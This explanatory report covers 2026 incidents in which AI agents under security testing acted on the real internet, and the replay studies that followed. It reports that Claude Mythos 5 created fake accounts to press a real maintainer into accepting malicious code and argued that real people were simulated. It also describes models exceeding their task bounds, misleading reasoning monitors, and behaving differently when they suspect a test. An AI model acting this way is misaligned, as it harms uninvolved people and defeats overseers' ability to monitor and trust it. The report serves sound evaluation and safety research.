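In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the real internet and turned off some safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and discovered that some agents had acted against real people and organisations.

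In the worst incident, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The model created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, and kept trying after an outsider warned that the code was malicious. The maintainer never accepted it, and the institute found no resulting harm.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

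Nine runs out of 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 10 to 36 percent. This rate is hard to interpret because the runs weren't alike. Some had faulty instructions that put the network needed for the solution off limits, and in 7 of 10 such runs Mythos 5 tried to attack that network anyway. The attack on the software project happened in only one of the 43 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 0.1 percent to about 12 percent.

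The log didn't establish the cause either. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute's researchers were still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". If the agent acted only because it lacked information, clearer information should have stopped it, and a replay could test that.

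### How the institute replayed it

The institute summarised the replay in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

An agent on a long task produces more text than its model can read at once, so software periodically has the model summarise its work so far and replaces the earlier log with the summary. The researchers made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access imitated the tools, using information from the original log, so nothing the model did could reach a real person.

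The researchers first replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" in the summary, because these wrongly described real people as part of the exercise. Then they added clarifications, which suggested or stated that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They tested nine versions, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications, and ran each version 25 times on each of ten models, for a total of 225 runs per model.

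Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. Its true rate in this situation was probably above 89 percent, by the equation behind the rule of three. The researchers also stopped the model and asked it about the developer. Once it had about four clarifications, it answered more than half the time that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task from the same summary, it still attacked.

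They then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This was a large drop, so the ban clearly had an effect, while the 16 pieces of information did not. But the confidence interval for the attack rate is about 3 to 31 percent, so such a ban is not enough on its own.

The replay therefore showed that the attack wasn't a fluke once the agent had come this far, and that missing information about the developer can't explain it. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack, as Mythos 5 did, in situations where, if asked, they answered that it would harm real people. For some models, this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, a clear gap remained for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

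No run repeated the incident under exactly the same conditions. The summary differed from the original even without clarifications, and a simulator replaced the internet. For the other models, the summary also described work that a different model had done.

### Bad arguments in one direction

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted them in the model's answers about whether the developer was real. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

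Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. That is suspicious but partly expected, because the developer was real and a model doesn't need bad arguments to reach a true conclusion that the evidence supports. A stronger test would include cases where the other person really was part of the exercise, to see whether Mythos 5 then argued badly for the opposite conclusion. The comparison with other models is more persuasive, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which a lack of ability doesn't explain.

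The researchers used another Anthropic model, Opus 5, to classify what every model did and wrote. Opus 5 was also one of the models in the experiment, and its judgements may contain errors that repeated runs wouldn't reveal.

### Starting from new scenarios

To see whether the behaviour went beyond one incident, the researchers also had software write 100 new scenarios. In each, an agent had a security exercise to solve and a summary of failed attempts so far. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole exercise, so no action had real effects. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

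| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
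| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column is as important as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mainly wrote that the attack would be difficult, so it might well attack if the obstacles were smaller. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it filled the available memory before the exercise ended.

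Several models that frequently continued the July attack hardly ever delivered one in the new scenarios. This is partly because the replay also counted preparations as attacks, while this table counts only attempted deliveries. The starting point probably matters too, since each model took over an attack already under way in the replay but had to begin one in the new scenarios. The difference is like that between the airline's 100 percent and 2 percent, and a regulator who quoted only the replay would make most of these models look far more dangerous than the scenarios suggest.

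### Anthropic's replays of three other incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that description in September. Anthropic now thinks it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", since its only evidence was what the model wrote. Replaying these three incidents helped change its view. Anthropic found the fourth incident later and had not yet studied it as closely.

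In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to this plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it kept acting outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs with or without these signs. It stopped uploading the software by its original route only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the software in 22 percent of runs.

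Reminders about the limits of the task worked, but wore off quickly:

| Model turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This may help explain why 16 clarifications had so little effect in the institute's replay. They were in a long summary that got further back in the context as the model worked, whereas Anthropic's flat statement came immediately before the model's next step. This is only a guess, though, because the two experiments concern different incidents.

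A single run can make a model look safer than it is. In another case, an unreleased research model attacked several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, about 43 percent of runs would stop within a hundred actions. If the chances were strongly linked, most runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

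In a third case, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. Its attack rate fell significantly when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5, by contrast, had needed an unmistakable statement just before it acted, so the three incidents that looked alike in July turned out to need different remedies.

### Where the investigators agree and differ

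Anthropic published its own study of the July test, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October as the institute published its study. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic's study examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task, and rated the worst run about as serious as the model's earlier upload of malicious software. In September Anthropic had found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in the four earlier incidents, but it called the conduct in the July test "a severe form of dishonesty".

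Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared, that its reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and that newer Anthropic models behaved better. Their agreement lends these findings some support because they used different methods, but the results aren't fully independent because the two groups shared and discussed them during the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is now reviewing the records separately.

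Anthropic and the institute found very different rates for the newer models. In Anthropic's simulated version of the earlier incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. In the institute's 100 scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in 1 percent of runs or fewer. The scenarios and definitions differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but an attack rate quoted for Opus 5 is incomplete without the conditions that produced it.

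The investigators also disagree about why newer models do better. Anthropic suggests that its training has improved, and found that more training exercises on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. The institute says it can't tell whether this is the reason or whether the newer models more often realise that someone is testing them.

### When a model suspects a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test exaggerates the danger. Test awareness can also hide danger, because a model may behave better than usual when it thinks testers are checking its conduct.

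An inspector who books a flight under the name "Test Passenger" might get a more careful decision from the refund agent than real customers do. If she repeated the request a thousand times, she would get a precise approval rate, but only for passengers the agent takes for inspectors.

In the institute's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning invented results, so its attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2 percent of runs that it might be undergoing a test of its conduct, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it described such a test 45 percent of the time. The newer Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often and attacked less.

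In December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in such a test. The test therefore gave almost no information about how the model behaves when the thought doesn't occur to it. In a test of 300 runs, for example, the other 4 percent would be 12 runs, and 12 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 22 percent. Even in those 12, the model might have suspected a test without writing it down.

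But the figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was pretending, or that it would behave badly in ordinary use. A model can consider a possibility and reject it, or accept it without changing how it acts. Mythos 5.2's suspicion was also correct, and a capable model should probably notice when a scenario looks artificial.

To find out whether a suspicion changes behaviour, researchers have to change the suspicion and keep everything else fixed. Anthropic did something close to this with its research model by writing the first words of the model's reasoning. The model stopped its attack in every run when those words described the surroundings as real, and in none when they described them as simulated. In contrast, Mythos 5 changed what it wrote when it saw signs that its surroundings were real, but hardly changed what it did. The effect evidently differs between models, and the same may be true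 of suspicions about a test of conduct. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra did worse work when a task's stated purpose was safety research is a related warning that a model's performance can change with its reading of the situation.

Models can also suspect a simulation when they are doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 percent for how often a model showed awareness of being in a simulation during real work inside the company. In the July test, Mythos 5 called real people simulated and attacked them. The researchers therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has written that nothing is real. That seems right, but it helps only with bad behaviour that testers see, and good behaviour is still hard to interpret when the model suspects a simulation.

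### Searching the logs

Investigators can replay only the incidents they find. After the July test, the institute scanned about 40,000 older logs, containing close to four million messages, for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 logs of security tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of logs, one of which contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million logs of many kinds. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, which flagged 9.2 million, and then had Claude review those. This wider search turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

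Using a model to read the logs makes such a search possible, but that model can be fooled. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled them into treating everything as simulated. An accurate log of actions is therefore more useful than the model's explanation of them. For example, an airline should record what its refund agent looked up and paid out, as well as the agent's stated reasons.

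### Counts without a denominator

The four incidents involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 had attacked the same target in four separate runs. The first search covered 141,000 logs and included six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500. The second covered 481 million logs and included all seven, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of logs, including many from work unrelated to security, and not because the models were safer.

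Neither figure is a failure rate for the conditions that produced the incidents. To calculate one, Anthropic would have to count the runs in which a model had a target to attack, an open connection and no easy solution. The institute's 9 in 43 is closer to such a rate for its own test, because the institute gave the agents internet access on purpose and knows how many runs there were.

Public collections of AI incidents usually lack even a rough count of the requests each system handled. An airline whose AI agent has 40 reported refund mistakes may have handled 4,000 requests or 4 million. If a second airline has 10 reports, its agent may be more reliable or less busy, or its passengers may not have noticed the mistakes. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will also report more incidents than one that doesn't, so a ranking by number of reports could make the more careful company look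 worse.

Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They want reports to state how much people used the system, and public registers to list how many copies are in service, how many hours they run or how often they call a tool. For a refund agent, the obvious measure of use is the number of requests of each kind, which the airline can get from its booking records.

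## What laws, standards and government testers ask for

The law partly determines whether an investigator can get the logs, the booking records and the old version of a model, because it sets what the airline must keep. Public bodies have written several relevant documents, but few are binding.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its questionnaire for developers in July 2020. Article 15 of the EU's later AI Act covers the performance of high-risk systems. A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a draft on benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a vocabulary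 of AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022.

| Document | Legal force | On reliability | On repeating results | Evidence | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment list, 2020 | None | Could low reliability cause damage? | Has the developer tested which conditions affect reproducibility? | Documented tests, logs, a tested fallback plan | July 2020 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, with consistent performance over the system's life | Not mentioned | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
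| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Test results should carry over to real use | Tests should be reproducible | Reports to the EU's AI Office, usually with outside testers | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Systems should be "valid and reliable" | Test processes should be objective, repeatable or scalable | Documented test sets, measures and limits | January 2023 |
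| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Claims should not go beyond what a benchmark measures | Testers should share details of the test | Settings, results and their uncertainty | Draft of January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Voluntary vocabulary | "Consistent intended behaviour and results" | Not defined | None | 2022 |

Under the Code and the NIST documents, tests should be repeatable, whereas the expert group had listed reproducibility as a property of a trustworthy system. Moving the requirement to the test makes sense because it lets a developer sell a system whose answers vary, as long as other people can measure how much they vary and get about the same figure.

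### A questionnaire with no pass mark

In its 2020 list, the expert group asks developers whether they monitor if the system is meeting its goals and have documented how they test its reliability and reproducibility. It also asks whether they have a procedure for handling results with a low confidence score and a way to tell when a change to the system calls for a new review.

These questions are useful to the airline because answering them honestly would require it to decide what to do when the provider updates the model, and who reviews refund requests that the agent is unsure about. But nearly all of them are about whether the developer has done something, not what it found. The airline could test its agent, discover that identical requests get different decisions, file the result and still answer yes to the questions about testing.

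The group set no minimum and told developers to align their testing with "appropriate levels of stability and reliability". Organisations may add questions or use only those they consider relevant, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list is trustworthy. A completed list is therefore weak evidence about a system, though completing it may well improve the system.

### What "consistently" means in the AI Act

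Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems that reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

The words "in those respects" in Article 15 tie consistency to the level of performance, not to individual decisions. Suppose a bank uses a system to assess loan applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk, and every month the system wrongly rejects 3 percent of sound applications, more or less at random. On this reading, its accuracy is consistent, even though a rejected applicant might have got the loan on a second try.

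A court could read the EU Artificial Intelligence Act more broadly. According to the Commission's summary, companies must also make their systems resilient to "errors, inconsistencies and faults". Two different decisions on the same application look like an inconsistency, though the Act doesn't define the word. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

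Companies must state the accuracy of a high-risk system in its instructions for use. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests documented error rates and limits as further evidence, along with reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions.

Article 15 doesn't use the word "reproducibility", but other parts of the Act are more useful to anyone who wants to repeat a test. Developers must test against measures and probability thresholds that they set beforehand, so they can't choose a standard after seeing the results. They must also keep signed and dated test reports, and their systems must log events automatically. Regulators can demand the training and test data and, in limited cases, the source code. Together, these materials make up a large part of what the expert group called "replication files" in 2019.

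Reproducibility might come back through metrology, the science of measurement. The EU AI Act's *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, working with metrology and benchmarking authorities. *Recital 74* (Mishcon de Reya), part of the Act's explanatory text, also refers to EU law on legal metrology. If metrologists help write the methods, they will probably bring their own definition of reproducibility, which requires results from different laboratories to agree.

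None of this would help the airline's passengers much, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but not airline refunds. A passenger who got the wrong decision would have to rely on ordinary consumer and contract law.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, its start date has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. So no company has yet had to show a regulator under it that its system performs consistently, and no court has had to decide what that means.

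The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards, including one on accuracy and one on robustness. The law presumes that a company following such a standard meets the corresponding requirement. The bodies missed their April 2025 deadline, and the first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was about quality management. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, mainly because of the missing standards.

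Without a standard, the bank can't know whether 3 percent is an "appropriate" error rate. A single figure for every use would be worse, since an error rate that is tolerable for sorting job applications may be too high for a medical device. A standard could do more good by specifying how many trials a company needs for a given claim, how it should choose the mix of cases, and which changes to the system require new trials.

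### Reproducible tests in the Code and the American guidance

As written, the Code of Practice has stricter rules for tests than any of the other documents. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter promise to evaluate their most capable models with scientific rigour. Their tests should be reproducible and have both internal validity, meaning that the result is correct for the test itself, and external validity, meaning that it is evidence of behaviour outside the test. A test of the refund agent in which a faulty script counted refusals as approvals would lack internal validity. A test that used only English messages would have external validity for English speakers but perhaps not for the passenger who writes in Polish.

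Signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can test the most capable models.

NIST takes its definition of reliability from another ISO/IEC document, TS 5723, which follows the classical engineering definition of failure-free operation. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results", which covers some of what the expert group meant by reproducibility. Under this definition, an agent is unreliable if it always misreads dates, because nobody intended the error, or if it decides by coin toss, because it isn't consistent. ISO and IEC have therefore published two definitions, and a company that claims "ISO reliability" should say which one it used.

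NIST's framework says test processes should be "objective, repeatable, or scalable". Taken literally, the "or" would allow a scalable test that nobody could repeat, though NIST surely didn't intend that. The framework also lists concerns about reproducibility among the ways AI differs from ordinary software.

NIST's 2026 work is more detailed. The draft AI 800-2 explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results with their uncertainty. A related report, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger set of questions they represent, as Miller and Wang do.

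### Twelve attempts on one network

Governments already act on repeated tests, although the standards are unfinished. On 1 December 2026, the British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported how three OpenAI models performed against Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network had strong security controls, and its builders had not planted a way in.

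GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, which puts its true success rate on this network above about 78 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the equation behind the rule of three. The lower bound for GPT-6 Astra is 76 percent, or 66 percent if the interrupted run counts as a failure. Excluding that run makes little difference here but could matter in a closer case, so testers should decide before they start which interruptions to exclude.

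The institute says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, the higher of two danger levels for hacking ability, for both models. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. The institute mainly tests the second ability.

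The definition concerns what a model *can* do, so a single genuine success would arguably be enough to meet it. Unlike the refund agent, which has to be right every time, an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeded in only one run out of five, someone with 12 attempts would have a 93 percent chance of at least one success. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run in the institute's test cost an estimated $50. A regulator therefore shouldn't take much comfort from a dangerous ability being unreliable. The repeated successes do rule out a fluke, and make the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol very hard to put down to chance.

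They can't make up for the limits of the setup. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't describe the versions the public uses. Nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. To find out how much that access helped, the institute would have to fix the error and run the models again.

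All twelve runs also used the same network, so they give little information about other cases, but OpenAI's definition refers to "hardened targets" in the plural.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, came to a more cautious conclusion about one of the models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results may not conflict, because the testers used different targets and may not mean the same thing by "hardened". On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. Nobody was trying to detect the model in the institute's test, so if those tasks measure how well a model avoids detection, the institute left out a skill in which the newer model had barely improved. The two organisations could resolve much of this uncertainty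 by testing the same model on each other's targets.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice would be sound even if the true success rate against a defended network were far below 78 percent. A decision to ban or license a model would need more evidence, starting with tests on several defended networks.

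### Who outside a company can repeat its tests

An outsider with an ordinary account can't repeat the institute's test, because OpenAI's public models have their safeguards on. Outsiders face the same problem whenever a company reports on its own models, because only the company has the unreleased versions, the internal logs and the test data.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that is reviewing the July incident, has worked with several levels of access. In June 2026, it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 hard software tasks, mostly by sending it requests as a customer would (METR, 2026). The model did so well that these tasks couldn't show an upper limit to its abilities. METR could run its own tests but had to rely partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

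*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions was low as of July. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out a tendency to act against human intentions. Because they worked only from the company's internal report, they could judge whether its conclusions followed from its tests but couldn't rerun the tests.

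Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. A reader still can't learn much from one uncensored review, since a company with a veto might block only the reviews it dislikes.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still remove sensitive information from the team's reports but can no longer veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has a defined scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors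 to delay publication.

| METR's work on Anthropic's models, 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5, June | The model, through requests, and a little extra information | Not stated | No upper limit found on 38 tasks |
| Review of the risk report, October | The internal report only | Veto and redaction, neither used | Risk probably low, evidence inadequate |
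| Assessment of research speed, November | The private report and extensive internal data | Redaction, used heavily | Risk low, but Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold |

The last row shows what evaluators can achieve with deeper access, and the main drawback of that access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could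 and couldn't discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, American companies also voluntarily committed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments don't specify what the auditors will do, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without running any tests itself.

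EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. This seems right, because a small team inside a company can reach a better judgement than a much larger group outside it, but the next team can't check the method unless it is written down.

### Publishing the tests or keeping them secret

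Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She doubts that auditors can "verify" the safety claims companies make today, because most are too vague to be true or false. She would rather have investigators produce evidence that other scientists can interpret.

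She gives several reasons. Companies could copy each other's safety methods. The accounts they publish now are too brief for that, and private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join in. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, so a company couldn't get away with hiring a friendly one who approved everything after a cursory check.

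When evidence stays private, readers can misjudge the size of an effect. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that a factor above 2 was plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but a reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3.

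There are also good reasons for secrecy, such as preventing contamination. If test questions and answers are on the web, the next model may learn them in training, and its score will partly measure memory. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on a public hacking benchmark and 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The gap may be due partly to contamination and partly to the new flaws being harder. Either way, the 100 percent score was a poor guide to how the model would do on new flaws.

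Publishing a test's questions lets other people repeat the test but can spoil it for later models, which may be trained on them. Publication doesn't spoil the test for a model whose training has already ended, provided the model can't look up the answers online. A tester could publish her questions with the results, so that others can check the results on the same version of the model. She could then write new questions for the next version, though this costs money each time.

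Security is a stronger reason to withhold details, since a full record of how a model broke into a network could teach others to do the same. This reason is often temporary. If the record reveals a flaw in real software, publishing it becomes much safer once most users have installed the fix.

Trade secrets are harder to judge from outside. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This could serve safety as well as commercial interests if faster competitors would make AI more dangerous. But the safety reason is also convenient for the company, and the public can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies. In 2020, the High-Level Expert Group on AI said that independent auditors should be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights or safety, but that business models and intellectual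 property need not always be public.

Even supporters of openness don't publish everything. Cotra says that METR described its methods in its report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face but did not share its prompts or code. A description of methods alone falls well short of a replication file by the expert group's 2019 standard.

The airline inspector faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If she publishes her hundred refund messages before the test, the airline can tune its agent to them, but if she never releases them, the airline can fairly object that they were unclear or that her answer key was wrong. She could publish her method, her definition of a mistake and the number of runs in advance, have a second regulator repeat the test with the same messages, and release the messages once both have finished.
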